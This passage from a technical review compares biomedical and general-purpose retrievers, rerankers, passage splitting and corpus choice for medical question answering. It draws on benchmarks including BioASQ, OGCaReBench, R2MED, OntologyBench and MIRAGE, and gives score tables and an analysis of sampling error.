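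By this rule, fusing BM25 with MedCPT's retriever should work well on NFCorpus, where they score 0.325 and 0.340. On BioASQ, BM25 leads by 0.133, so plain RRF could easily do worse than BM25 alone. Jin and colleagues propose such hybrids but do not test them, and later studies that fuse the two on MIRAGE mostly judge the fusion by answer accuracy.

The hospital-notes study, *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, gives BM25 more weight in fusion because BM25 worked better on these notes. Each passage scores 0.3/(60 + dense rank) + 0.7/(60 + BM25 rank). The right passage was in the top ten for 43.7% of questions with BM25 alone, 37.9% with the dense retriever alone, and 46.6% with fusion. The researchers chose the weights on the same 200 patients, so these figures may slightly overstate the gain from fusion.

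MedCPT's reranker then added far more than fusion had, lifting the share of questions with the right passage in the top ten to 60.6%. It reordered up to 60 passages per question, the top 30 from each retriever. The right passage was among them for 778 questions (77.8%), the most any reranker could have reached with those candidates, and MedCPT's reranker put it in the top ten for 606 of these.

A good reranker makes the choice of first stage less important. Chauhan and Agarwal passed the top 30 candidates from each method to a general-purpose BGE reranker. On SciFact, candidates from BGE-small alone scored 0.739 after reranking, and candidates from RRF scored 0.740. Fusion kept a clear advantage only on TREC-COVID (0.852 against 0.808) and on one dataset of arguments, where reranking lowered the scores.

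In these results, BGE-small with the BGE reranker, a current general-purpose counterpart to the full MedCPT system, averages 0.519 on the four shared tasks, compared with MedCPT's 0.499. MedCPT is ahead by 0.015 on NFCorpus and 0.022 on SciFact, but behind on SciDocs, with 0.172 against 0.190. The general-purpose pair's lead comes mostly from TREC-COVID, where it scores 0.808 against MedCPT's 0.709.

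Reranking took much longer than rank fusion on a consumer computer without a separate graphics card. Reranking 30 passages took about 1.6 seconds, while the fusion step took less than a tenth of a millisecond. A BM25 search took 1 to 4 milliseconds.

### BM25 with MedCPT's reranker on PubMed

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested BM25 as the first stage and MedCPT's cross-encoder as the second, the pairing missing from Jin and colleagues' table. They call this a hybrid, but it involves no rank fusion. Their questions come from BioASQ. They excluded questions that ask for a single fact or a list, because these often need an article's full text, and questions with no labelled article in the corpus.

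The comparison used a random tenth of PubMed (2.4 million abstracts) as the search corpus, and GPT-3.5 answered from the results. BioBERT is a biomedical language model that was not trained for search.

| Retriever | Recall | Precision | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, then MedCPT's reranker | 0.567 | 0.319 | 0.86 |
| BM25 | 0.537 | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| MedCPT | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.83 |
| BioBERT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

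MedCPT found about half as many of the labelled articles as BM25, consistent with its poor BioASQ score in 2023. Yet GPT-3.5 answered more questions correctly with MedCPT's results than with BM25's. This may be partly because BioASQ's labels are incomplete, as Stuhlmann and colleagues note, so some of the articles MedCPT found may be relevant but unlabelled.

The set-up also favoured MedCPT. When producing answers, the system reranked MedCPT's results with the cross-encoder and dropped any article with a negative score, but it passed BM25's results to GPT-3.5 unchanged. Applying the same reranking and filtering to BM25's results raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.86, although recall and precision hardly changed. That gain probably came from reordering the abstracts and removing irrelevant ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the reranker than for MedCPT's retriever.

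BM25 was also the fastest search, taking 82 milliseconds per question in Elasticsearch, a search engine built on Lucene. Comparing the question's vector with all 2.4 million stored vectors took 657 milliseconds in FAISS and 24.6 seconds in Elasticsearch.

Stuhlmann and colleagues then searched all 24 million abstracts with BM25 and the reranker, varying how many BM25 results the reranker scored before the system kept the top ten.

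| Abstracts reranked | Answer accuracy | Search and reranking time | Total time with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.39 s | 1.52 s |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.82 s | 1.91 s |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.54 s | 2.62 s |

The recommended number of abstracts to rerank is 50. The accuracy figures have no margins of error, and the 0.01 difference between 20 and 50 abstracts is too small to rely on, so 20 may be the better choice where speed matters. Reranking 100 abstracts more than tripled the search time compared with 20 and brought no gain.

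### Five strategies on a small BioASQ corpus

Bal and Puhan compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 BioASQ questions and held everything else fixed. Their corpus had only 40,181 passages. All five methods used OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding-3-small for the vectors and gave ten passages to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers.

- Dense search returned the ten passages most similar to the question.
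- The hybrid fused BM25 and dense results by RRF, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.
- Reranking took the top 30 dense results and reordered them with a MiniLM cross-encoder trained on web searches.
- Multi-query expansion searched with three rewordings of the question.
- Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) picked passages that were relevant but unlike those already chosen.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the results from 0 to 1. Precision and recall here are the model's judgements of the passages, not counts of labelled articles. Faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer's claims, and relevancy measures whether the answer addresses the question.

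| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| Hybrid with BM25 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 | 0.820 |
| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 | 0.827 |
| Multi-query expansion | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| MMR | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 | 0.787 |
| No passages | 0 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.287 | 0.316 |

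Reranking scored highest, but only by 0.005 over plain dense search. Even its advantage in precision is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.818 to 0.885 for reranking and 0.766 to 0.846 for dense search). Multi-query expansion clearly lowered precision, and MMR clearly lowered recall because it skips passages similar to those already chosen, including some with evidence the answer needed.

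Bal and Puhan had expected the hybrid to beat dense search. They suggest their fixed weights did not suit the questions, most of which require combining several passages, a task where exact terms help less. The small corpus probably matters too. Dense search reached a recall of 0.887 among 40,181 passages, which left BM25 little to add. By contrast, Stuhlmann and colleagues searched 60 times as many abstracts, and MedCPT's vectors missed most of the labelled articles.

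The faithfulness scores barely vary, and the highest belongs to the condition with no passages. The grading counts claims that contradict the passages, so an answer written without passages has nothing to contradict. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own answers, which may have favoured its own style in every condition. The small gain from reranking came from a model trained on web searches. The study included no biomedical retriever or reranker, and MedCPT's reranker might have done better on the same candidates.

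## Search quality on clinical cases, exam questions and coded terms

MedCPT's BEIR scores come mostly from short queries searched against titles and abstracts. A doctor asking a language model about a patient may type two paragraphs of history, and the best evidence may be a case report or a textbook chapter. Several benchmarks published since 2024 test retrievers on this kind of material.

### Rare cases searched against case reports

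*When Cases Get Rare* introduced the benchmark OGCaReBench in May 2026. Its 639 questions, each based on a published case report, are about patients whom standard guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 extracted from each report the patient's history up to a decision, the obstacles to standard care, and what the doctors did next. In one case, a woman in her 70s with liver disease was bleeding from swollen veins around the rectum, and a clot and abdominal fluid ruled out the usual procedures. The correct answer is to close the veins by puncturing one of them directly through an opening in the pelvis.

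A patient history copied from the report would be too easy to match to it, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4 change details such as the patient's age, replace medical terms with equivalents and add unrelated illnesses. Physicians then rated each question and answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those rated 4 or 5. The questions average 481 tokens, compared with 177 for the licensing-exam questions in MIRAGE.

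The retriever has to find the source report among 53,617 reports that average 2,730 tokens. Only the source report counts as relevant, so the retriever gets no credit for finding an equally useful report.

| Retriever | Kind | Parameters (millions) | nDCG@10 | Source report ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | General-purpose | 335 | 0.759 | 64.3% |
| BMRetriever | Biomedical | 410 | 0.709 | 60.6% |
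| BM25 | Lexical | – | 0.673 | 56.0% |
| BGE-base | General-purpose | 109 | 0.671 | 53.8% |
| MedEmbed-large | Biomedical | 335 | 0.651 | 50.4% |
| MedEmbed-base | Biomedical | 109 | 0.615 | 47.9% |
| BGE-small | General-purpose | 33 | 0.589 | 45.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web searches | General-purpose | 110 | 0.529 | 40.7% |
| MedEmbed-small | Biomedical | 33 | 0.528 | 37.9% |
| Contriever | General-purpose | 110 | 0.485 | 38.5% |
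| MedCPT | Biomedical | 109 | 0.348 | 20.8% |

BGE scores higher than MedEmbed at all three sizes, by 0.061 for the small models, 0.056 for the base and 0.108 for the large. MedEmbed-small started as BGE-small, so its extra training on synthetic medical queries seems to have lowered its score on these cases. BM25 scores higher than every dense retriever except BGE-large and BMRetriever, probably because a two-paragraph history still contains many of the source report's rare terms after rewriting.

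MedCPT scored about half as high as BGE-base, which is surprising because the two models list the same number of parameters. MedCPT's biomedical starting model, PubMedBERT, is unlikely to be the cause, because another retriever built on it scored 0.519. MedCPT usually finds the right report but often ranks it too low. The report is in the top 100 for 83.1% of questions but in the top ten for only 51.3%.

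### Three possible reasons for MedCPT's low score

The questions are much longer than the PubMed searches MedCPT trained on, most of which were keyword queries. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested the effect of query style by changing the queries while keeping the documents the same. The study used three collections of 500 documents each: patient summaries from published case reports, dictated clinical notes, and notes written by a language model. Each document had a keyword query of three to six terms and a natural-language query, usually the document's first sentence or two. The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the document that the query came from.

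| Retriever | Case summaries, keywords | Case summaries, sentences | Dictated notes, keywords | Dictated notes, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.881 | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.883 |
| Nomic (general-purpose) | 0.460 | 0.950 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| BGE-base (general-purpose) | 0.459 | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.882 |
| MedCPT (biomedical) | 0.569 | 0.720 | 0.624 | 0.725 |
| BioLORD (biomedical) | 0.225 | 0.884 | 0.581 | 0.769 |

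On case summaries, MedCPT was the best dense retriever for keyword queries but fell well behind Nomic and BGE-base on sentence queries. The documents were the same for both query types, so the wording of the queries must have caused the change. Mikkelsen attributes this to MedCPT's training on PubMed searches.

These scores are high partly because the queries come from the documents themselves, and BM25 is almost certain to find a summary from its own opening sentence. Mikkelsen checked this by having GPT-4o write new queries from extracted details such as the diagnosis, without seeing the full text. The retrievers ranked in broadly the same order, and BM25 still scored 0.980 on case summaries with sentence queries. Searching 500 documents is also far easier than searching PubMed.

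Wording and document type probably affect MedCPT's results more than query length does. *R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on 876 medical queries in eight datasets. MedCPT trailed Contriever by 0.105 on questions from an online medical forum, which average 107 tokens, and by 0.001 on treatment questions, which average 449. The forum questions are written in everyday language, and the documents are web pages.

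The second possible reason is that retrieval in OGCaReBench is over full case reports, while MedCPT was trained on titles and abstracts. When the researchers indexed only the first 512 tokens of each report, MedCPT scored 0.289 and the original Contriever 0.232. When they indexed whole reports in overlapping pieces, MedCPT rose only to 0.348, but Contriever rose to 0.485. The opening of a report probably resembles an abstract more than the rest does, so these results are consistent with MedCPT handling the body of a report poorly. In Mikkelsen's tests, MedCPT did slightly better on longer case summaries than on shorter ones, but those summaries had a median length of 397 tokens, not much more than an abstract.

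The third possibility is that the model was used incorrectly. NCBI says that searching articles with a query requires both of MedCPT's encoders. A developer who uses the query encoder for the articles too will get no error message, because both encoders produce vectors of 768 numbers, but the scores will compare vectors that the retriever was never trained to match.

*When Cases Get Rare* lists the model as "MedCPT-Query-Encoder" with 109 million parameters, the size of one encoder, and doesn't state which encoder processed the reports. The label may only be shorthand. Even if the researchers used only one encoder, that wouldn't explain MedCPT's weak results elsewhere. R2MED lists MedCPT at 220 million parameters, which suggests both encoders were used, and MedCPT still came last of 15 retrievers. Mikkelsen states that both were used, and MedCPT still fell behind on sentence queries. None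 of these studies compares one encoder with both on the same questions, so the effect of using only one is unknown.

MedCPT's article encoder normally takes a title as part of its input. A passage from the middle of a report has no title of its own, so adding the report's title to every passage might improve results. The released model also differs slightly from the one in the original paper, according to NCBI's *MedCPT Article Encoder*, so a developer whose scores differ slightly from the published ones hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

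Implementation problems affect general-purpose models too. Mikkelsen reports that E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose retriever, came last on every collection when run with the developer's recommended settings, scoring 0.062 on dictated notes. Combining the token vectors differently raised that score to 0.344. A set-up error seems more likely than Mikkelsen's explanation, a mismatch between the model's training and clinical text, because in R2MED the same model beat BM25 by 0.312 to 0.217 on cases drawn from the same collection of patient summaries.

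### Splitting long reports into passages

How a system splits long documents can matter more than which retriever it uses. BGE-large scored 0.497 on OGCaReBench when the researchers cut off every report and question at 512 tokens, and 0.759 when they split both into overlapping windows. Nearly all of the gain came from splitting the reports, since the score was 0.747 with split reports and cut-off questions.

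Each window holds up to 512 tokens, and a new one starts every 128 tokens, so a report of average length produces about 19 windows. Each window has its own vector, and the whole collection has about a million. A report's score is the score of its best window, so one relevant paragraph can be enough to rank a long report highly.

The overlap accounts for much of the gain. When windows started every 512 tokens, with no overlap, BGE-large scored 0.635 and BMRetriever's score fell from 0.709 to 0.558. Starting a new window every 128 tokens makes it more likely that some window contains a whole relevant passage, but it requires storing and searching about three times as many vectors. Longer windows didn't help. BMRetriever can process 1,024 tokens at once, but it scored 0.601 at that length, perhaps because a single vector has to summarise twice as much text.

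Splitting documents explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores in Mikkelsen's study, compared with 40.8% for the choice of model, 24.6% for the document collection and 19.2% for the query format. Most of the documents were short enough for a retriever to encode whole.

### Reranking the case reports

The researchers also reordered each dense retriever's top 100 reports with MedCPT's reranker or with BGE-reranker-large, a general-purpose model. MedCPT's reranker raised nDCG@10 for 13 of the 14 retrievers but lowered it for BGE-large by 3.2%, from 0.759 to about 0.735. The weakest retrievers gained most. MedCPT's own retriever improved by 48.7%, to about 0.52, which is still below BM25 without a reranker.

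BGE-reranker-large lowered nDCG@10 for 13 of the 14 retrievers and cut BGE-large's score almost in half. The paper doesn't explain why, but the results suggest that MedCPT's biomedical training is more useful in its reranker than in its retriever on these cases. Training on non-keyword queries and hard negatives probably prepares MedCPT's reranker better for detailed questions. A team that already has a retriever as strong as BGE-large may not benefit from this reranker and should test it before adding it.

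### Better search and better answers on rare cases

Nine language models answered the OGCaReBench questions in free text, first without retrieved reports and then with one, three or five. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer recommended the same main step as the source report. Internal medicine physicians agreed with its verdict in 93 of 100 sampled cases.

GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 82.2% with five reports from BGE-large. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with five reports for four of the models. Its first row shows how often the source report was among the five.

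| | No reports | BM25 | BMRetriever | BGE-large | Source report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source report retrieved | – | 72.6 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 82.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 78.7 |

Retrieval helped far more than the choice of retriever did. The retrievers were compared in 25 settings, one for each combination of model and number of reports. BGE-large led to more correct answers than BM25 in 20 of the 25, and its average advantage across all 25 was 2.3 percentage points. BMRetriever found the source report more often than BM25 did, but BM25 led to more correct answers in 15 of the 25.

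GPT-5.2's results with a single report show why a large gain in search can produce such a small gain in answers. BGE-large ranked the source report first for 64.3% of the questions and BM25 for 56.0%, a gap of 8.3 points. The source report raises GPT-5.2's accuracy by 33.8 points, from 56.0% to 89.8%. If that gain applied equally to all questions, the better search would add about 8.3% of 33.8, or 2.8 points, but accuracy was 76.8% with BGE-large and 77.0% with BM25. Sampling error could hide a 2.8-point gain, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 with three BGE-large reports runs from 78.1% to 84.2%. Reports on similar patients may also have helped when the source report was missing.

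More reports can make the answers worse when the model has little room for them. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which three reports of average length would fill on their own. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% with one BGE-large report to 47.6% with three. MedGemma has a much larger window, but its accuracy with BM25 still fell from 62.0% with three reports to 50.7% with five.

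GPT-o4-mini scored lower when it ran its own searches than when it was given the top results. Its "deep research" version, which could search both the case reports and the web, scored 53.5%. The ordinary version scored 51.8% without retrieval and 77.8% with three reports retrieved by BGE-large.

The models still made errors when they had the source report. For GPT-5.2 and three other general-purpose models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, often by adding treatment steps. Some of the answers marked wrong would probably satisfy a clinician. In one case, a model recommended only starting the drug pembrolizumab and was marked wrong because the expected answer also included readmitting the patient and repeating the brain scan. Strict marking therefore partly sets the upper limit on accuracy, which better retrieval cannot raise.

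### Questions that don't name their subject

R2MED includes many questions that describe a disease without naming it. One exam question considered for the benchmark describes a 19-year-old with pale skin and a biopsy that found no pigment-producing cells, but doesn't mention the diagnosis, vitiligo.

R2MED has three kinds of task. In the first, the retriever must find web pages that support the answer to a question from an online forum. In the second, it must find evidence on which test, diagnosis or treatment suits a patient. In the third, it must find other patients with the same diagnosis. R2MED excludes exam questions that more than one of four small language models could answer, so the remaining ones are unusually hard.

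The benchmark's relevance labels are unlikely to be biased against MedCPT. To find relevant passages beyond the initial set, the researchers pooled results from BM25, MedCPT and BGE-large, searching with the question, the answer and a reasoned explanation. GPT-4o graded the pooled passages, and people with medical training reviewed the results. Missing labels are more likely to lower the scores of retrievers outside the pool.

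| Retriever | Kind | Parameters | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | General-purpose | 7 billion | 0.314 |
| GritLM | General-purpose | 7 billion | 0.311 |
| BMRetriever | Biomedical | 7 billion | 0.302 |
| E5-Mistral | General-purpose | 7 billion | 0.249 |
| BMRetriever | Biomedical | 2 billion | 0.247 |
| BMRetriever | Biomedical | 410 million | 0.181 |
| BGE-large | General-purpose | 335 million | 0.170 |
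| BM25 | Lexical | – | 0.151 |
| Contriever | General-purpose | 110 million | 0.118 |
| MedCPT | Biomedical | 220 million | 0.090 |

Model size made a much larger difference than biomedical training. BMRetriever's score rose from 0.181 to 0.302 as it grew from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, while biomedical and general-purpose models of similar size had similar scores. Biomedical training may have helped more on treatment questions, where the documents are PubMed articles. The largest BMRetriever scored 0.469 on these questions, and NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.441. On exam questions about the diagnosis, the best retriever scored 0.199 and BM25 scored 0.026.

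HyDE can improve search by having a language model write a passage that might answer the question, which the retriever then uses as its query. With passages written by GPT-4o, BM25's score rose from 0.151 to 0.377 because the passages name the likely disease. That was higher than any retriever scored with the original questions. NV-Embed-v2 rose from 0.314 to 0.394. Bal and Puhan found that rewording BioASQ questions made the results worse, but those questions already named their subject.

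Zhang and colleagues also found that the more accurately a language model guessed the answer, the better the evidence it retrieved. In RAG, a wrong guess will therefore tend to return passages about the wrong disease, which the model may take as support for its guess. R2MED doesn't measure how often this happens, because it scores the search and not the final answers.

### Exam questions, passage length and the choice of corpus

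The best passage length also depends on the type of question. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026), from Columbia University, compared passages of 64 to 2,048 tokens using 25 queries from each of ten sources. A language model chose the more helpful of the passages that two set-ups returned at the same rank. It agreed with human judges in 87% of 100 sampled comparisons.

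Averaged over all queries, passage length made almost no difference, with each length winning between 48.4% and 51.6% of its comparisons. But exam questions did best with passages of 128 tokens, while scientific queries, such as article titles, did better with longer passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The result for scientific queries may be inflated, because comparing passages directly favours long ones, which can hold 16 times as much text. Exam questions did best with short passages despite this bias.

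Longer passages also take up more of the prompt, with five passages of 2,048 tokens using 10,240 tokens, compared with 640 for five of 128. MedRAG's StatPearls passages, and to a lesser extent its textbook passages, are already close to the length that worked best for exam questions in the Columbia study.

The corpus mattered more than passage length. A combined corpus won more than 63% of its comparisons against each individual source. Among the individual sources, textbooks did best on exam questions and Wikipedia on conversational ones. A retriever may therefore do poorly on exam questions only because it was searching PubMed abstracts when the answer was in a textbook. The Columbia study used Qwen3-Embedding, a general-purpose model, by default and reports no comparison between retrievers, so it is unclear whether a biomedical retriever would work best with the same passage lengths and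 sources.

### Concept names, diagnosis codes and combinations of findings

Hospital systems often store diagnoses and symptoms as standard terms, so a search may consist of a disease's alternative name or a list of coded findings. In *OntologyBench*, Zhang, Wasserman and Zhu tested such searches in September 2026, using ontologies (curated collections of linked concepts) that cover 6,611 diseases, 8,253 symptoms and other findings, and 2,345 genes.

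In the simplest tasks, the retriever receives an alternative name for a concept and has to find the concept's definition. Harder tasks require it to link a disease with its findings or genes. In the hardest, it receives three findings and has to find the diseases that cause all of them. The table gives nDCG@10 for the name tasks and the three-findings task.

| Retriever | Kind | Gene names | Names of findings | Disease names | Three findings to a disease |
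|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Lexical | 0.087 | 0.381 | 0.275 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | General-purpose | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.247 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion | General-purpose | 0.526 | 0.616 | 0.330 | 0.080 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | General-purpose | 0.747 | 0.860 | 0.516 | 0.169 |
| MedEmbed, 0.1 billion | Biomedical | 0.440 | 0.738 | 0.454 | 0.143 |
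| SapBERT, 0.1 billion | Biomedical | 0.670 | 0.818 | 0.476 | 0.131 |

Biomedical training helps with names. SapBERT, which was trained to represent synonyms for the same medical concept similarly, beat a Qwen3 model about 40 times its size on all three name tasks, though OpenAI's general-purpose model beat SapBERT on each of them. BM25 did badly because an alternative name often shares no words with the definition, a problem known as vocabulary mismatch. MedCPT and Contriever were not tested.

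None of these retrievers could reliably combine three findings. In 58.5% of the errors that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the top-ranked disease matched only some of the findings. Another 25.0% came from matching a nonspecific finding. Training the smaller Qwen3 model on all the benchmark's tasks raised its score from 0.109 to 0.313, and the rerankers tested added almost nothing.

A method that uses the ontology's own links between diseases and findings scored 0.739, though the comparison is uneven because those links also define the correct answers. The result still suggests that a system holding coded findings should first look up the diseases in the ontology, then use a text retriever to find literature about them.

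*Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search* (Excoffier, Roehr et al., 2024) tested 19 models on 100 codes from ICD-10-CM, the classification that US hospitals use for billing. GPT-3.5 reworded each code's description ten times, and the models tried to match each rewording to the original code. The best general-purpose model matched 84.0% exactly, and the best clinical model matched 64.4%. The study is sometimes read as evidence against biomedical models in general, but it tested only short code descriptions.

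The study mainly compared models trained for search or sentence similarity with clinical models that lacked such training. PubMedBERT matched 48.9% of the rewordings, and a version further trained on MS MARCO's web searches matched 78.1%. Excoffier and colleagues counted the second version as general-purpose, however, and did not test MedCPT or any other model trained for retrieval on biomedical data. Their results suggest that contrastive training helps, and OntologyBench has since tested biomedical models trained this way.

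### Choosing a retriever for each type of search

The best choice depends on both the query and the documents, as this table of the strongest results shows.

| Query | Documents | Strongest retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| A few keywords | Summaries of published cases | BM25, then MedCPT |
| A few keywords | Dictated clinical notes | General-purpose models, then BM25 |
| A long patient history | Full case reports | BGE-large, then BMRetriever and BM25 |
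| A description that doesn't name the disease | Textbooks, articles and similar cases | Models with 7 billion parameters, general-purpose or biomedical |
| An alternative name for a concept | Definitions | OpenAI's large general-purpose model, then SapBERT |
| Several coded findings | Diseases | A lookup in the ontology |

MedCPT's retriever is best suited to short keyword searches of PubMed-style text. For long patient histories, a strong general-purpose retriever is the better default, and BM25 is an inexpensive alternative that needs no special hardware. BMRetriever, which is also trained on biomedical text, is competitive in both tests that include it, so biomedical training alone does not explain the poor results of MedCPT's retriever on patient cases.

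A system that already uses MedCPT could have a language model reduce a patient's history to a few keywords before searching. Mikkelsen's keyword results and the gains from rewritten queries in R2MED suggest this could help, but neither study tested it with MedCPT on long histories. The keywords would have to include the detail that makes the case unusual, such as the clot that ruled out the standard procedures for the woman with bleeding veins.

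## Answer accuracy when only the retriever changes

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues published the first large medical comparison of retrievers by answer accuracy in which only the retriever changed. Five later studies used other models and corpora and newer retrievers.

### MIRAGE with GPT-3.5

Three of MIRAGE's five datasets contain multiple-choice exam questions. MMLU-Med has 1,089 questions on six subjects, including anatomy and genetics, MedQA-US has 1,273 patient cases from the US licensing exam, and MedMCQA has 4,183 questions from Indian entrance exams. The other two contain questions about research findings. PubMedQA has 500 questions with the options yes, no and maybe, and BioASQ has 618 yes-or-no questions.

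Xiong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare retrievers because it had gained more from retrieval than the five other models they tried. They gave it 32 passages per question. The table gives its accuracy in per cent when each retriever searched MedCorp, the four corpora combined. SPECTER is the retriever trained on citations, and the last two rows are for rankings merged by RRF.

| Retriever | MMLU-Med | MedQA-US | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Average |
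|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 72.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 74.3 | 60.69 |
| BM25 | 73.7 | 65.9 | 56.8 | 66.2 | 87.7 | 70.05 |
| Contriever | 75.5 | 64.1 | 56.1 | 62.4 | 85.0 | 68.61 |
| SPECTER | 74.4 | 65.4 | 54.4 | 55.8 | 73.1 | 64.63 |
| MedCPT | 74.8 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 66.4 | 85.9 | 70.06 |
| BM25 and MedCPT | 73.7 | 67.2 | 56.1 | 67.8 | 88.2 | 70.61 |
| All four | 75.5 | 66.6 | 58.0 | 67.4 | 90.3 | 71.57 |

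The average gives each dataset equal weight, so PubMedQA's 500 questions count as much as MedMCQA's 4,183. If every question counts equally, accuracy rises from 59.7% without passages to 63.6% with MedCPT, a gain of 3.9 points instead of 9.4. With this weighting, BM25 scores 63.8%, Contriever 62.9% and the fusion of all four retrievers 65.2%.

The test probably understates what a general-purpose retriever can do, because MedRAG uses the original Contriever rather than the stronger version fine-tuned on web searches.

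### Sampling error in the MIRAGE averages

A different set of exam questions would give slightly different scores. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 2.1 points for MedCPT on PubMedQA. Its errors on the other four datasets range from 0.77 to 1.40 points. The error of the average is

√(1.32² + 1.31² + 0.77² + 2.11² + 1.40²) / 5 = 0.65 points

If two such averages are independent, the error of their difference is about 0.65 × √2 = 0.92 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 1.8 points or more. MedCPT and BM25 differ by only 0.01 points. MedCPT's 1.45-point lead over Contriever is weak evidence of a real difference, as is the 1.51-point lead of the fusion of all four over MedCPT. Only SPECTER is clearly worse than the others.

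These thresholds are probably a little strict. All the retrievers were tested on the same questions, so some of the error cancels out when two of them are compared. A paired test would count the questions answered correctly with only one of the two, but the published tables contain only totals.

### Where the gain comes from

Nearly all the benefit of retrieval came from the two research datasets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, whose questions are answered in PubMed abstracts. With MedCPT, accuracy rose by 30.4 points on PubMedQA and 11.7 on BioASQ, which together make up 90% of the gain in average accuracy. With BM25 and Contriever, the two datasets make up 93% to 94% of the gain. Without retrieved passages, GPT-3.5 scored 36.0% on PubMedQA, little better than guessing among three options.

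On the three exam datasets, average accuracy was 64.4% without passages, 66.0% with MedCPT, 65.5% with BM25 and 65.2% with Contriever. The choice of retriever therefore made little difference on these datasets, which contain 85% of the benchmark's questions.

Stronger models gained even less on exams. Given 32 passages from the fused results of all four retrievers, GPT-4 improved from 39.6% to 70.6% on PubMedQA but got worse on all three exam datasets, where its average fell from 81.1% to 78.9%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that helpful passages for exam questions may be hard to find. Another likely reason is that GPT-4 could already answer most of the questions without retrieval, so a misleading passage could lower its accuracy more than a good one could raise it.

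### The ranking depends on the corpus

The retrievers rank differently when they search a single source instead of MedCorp. The table again gives GPT-3.5's average accuracy in per cent. Without retrieved passages, the average was 60.69%.

| Corpus | BM25 | Contriever | SPECTER | MedCPT | BM25 and MedCPT | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 69.23 | 68.20 | 64.41 | 69.38 | 70.26 | 69.71 |
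| StatPearls | 56.03 | 56.44 | 54.45 | 56.03 | 56.82 | 56.61 |
| Textbooks | 57.10 | 56.52 | 54.92 | 57.22 | 57.55 | 57.69 |
| Wikipedia | 57.74 | 58.08 | 55.51 | 58.95 | 60.14 | 59.14 |

Changing the corpus moves average accuracy by more than 10 points, while switching among BM25, Contriever and MedCPT moves it by about one. Every combination of a retriever with StatPearls, textbooks or Wikipedia scored below GPT-3.5 alone. For example, adding StatPearls passages retrieved by MedCPT lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 27.6% on PubMedQA and from 74.3% to 60.7% on BioASQ. StatPearls seldom covers the single study behind such a question, and GPT-3.5 did worse with off-target passages than with none.

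The same corpora can help with exam questions. Contriever searching StatPearls had the highest MedQA-US score in the comparison, 67.5%, against 64.9% for MedCPT on that corpus. Contriever was also the best single retriever on MMLU-Med and MedQA-US when it searched Wikipedia, which was part of its training text. MedCPT had the higher average score on Wikipedia because it did better on BioASQ.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that MedCPT is the most reliable of the four retrievers and consistently outperforms the others. Two of the paper's four authors, Qiao Jin and Zhiyong Lu, also developed MedCPT. The results only partly support the conclusion. MedCPT has the highest average of any single retriever on four of the five corpora and trails Contriever by only 0.41 points on the fifth, StatPearls. But its lead over the runner-up is never more than 0.87 points, which is within the sampling error,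 and BM25 does nearly as well on PubMed and MedCorp with far less computation.

### Five open models and ten datasets

In June 2026 Nourbakhsh and colleagues published a larger comparison, using models that a hospital could run on its own computers: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Each model answered questions from ten datasets, first without retrieved text and then with the top five passages from BM25, TF-IDF, MedCPT or a hybrid of BM25 and MedCPT.

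The researchers searched four corpora separately. The professional sources were 16.2 million PubMed abstracts and the textbook passages from MedRAG. The public sources were 1.2 million posts from Yahoo Answers and 112,165 patients' questions with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic.

Three of the datasets are the exam sets MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU. The table shows each method's average accuracy on them, in per cent, across the four corpora.

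| Model | No passages | BM25 | TF-IDF | MedCPT | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
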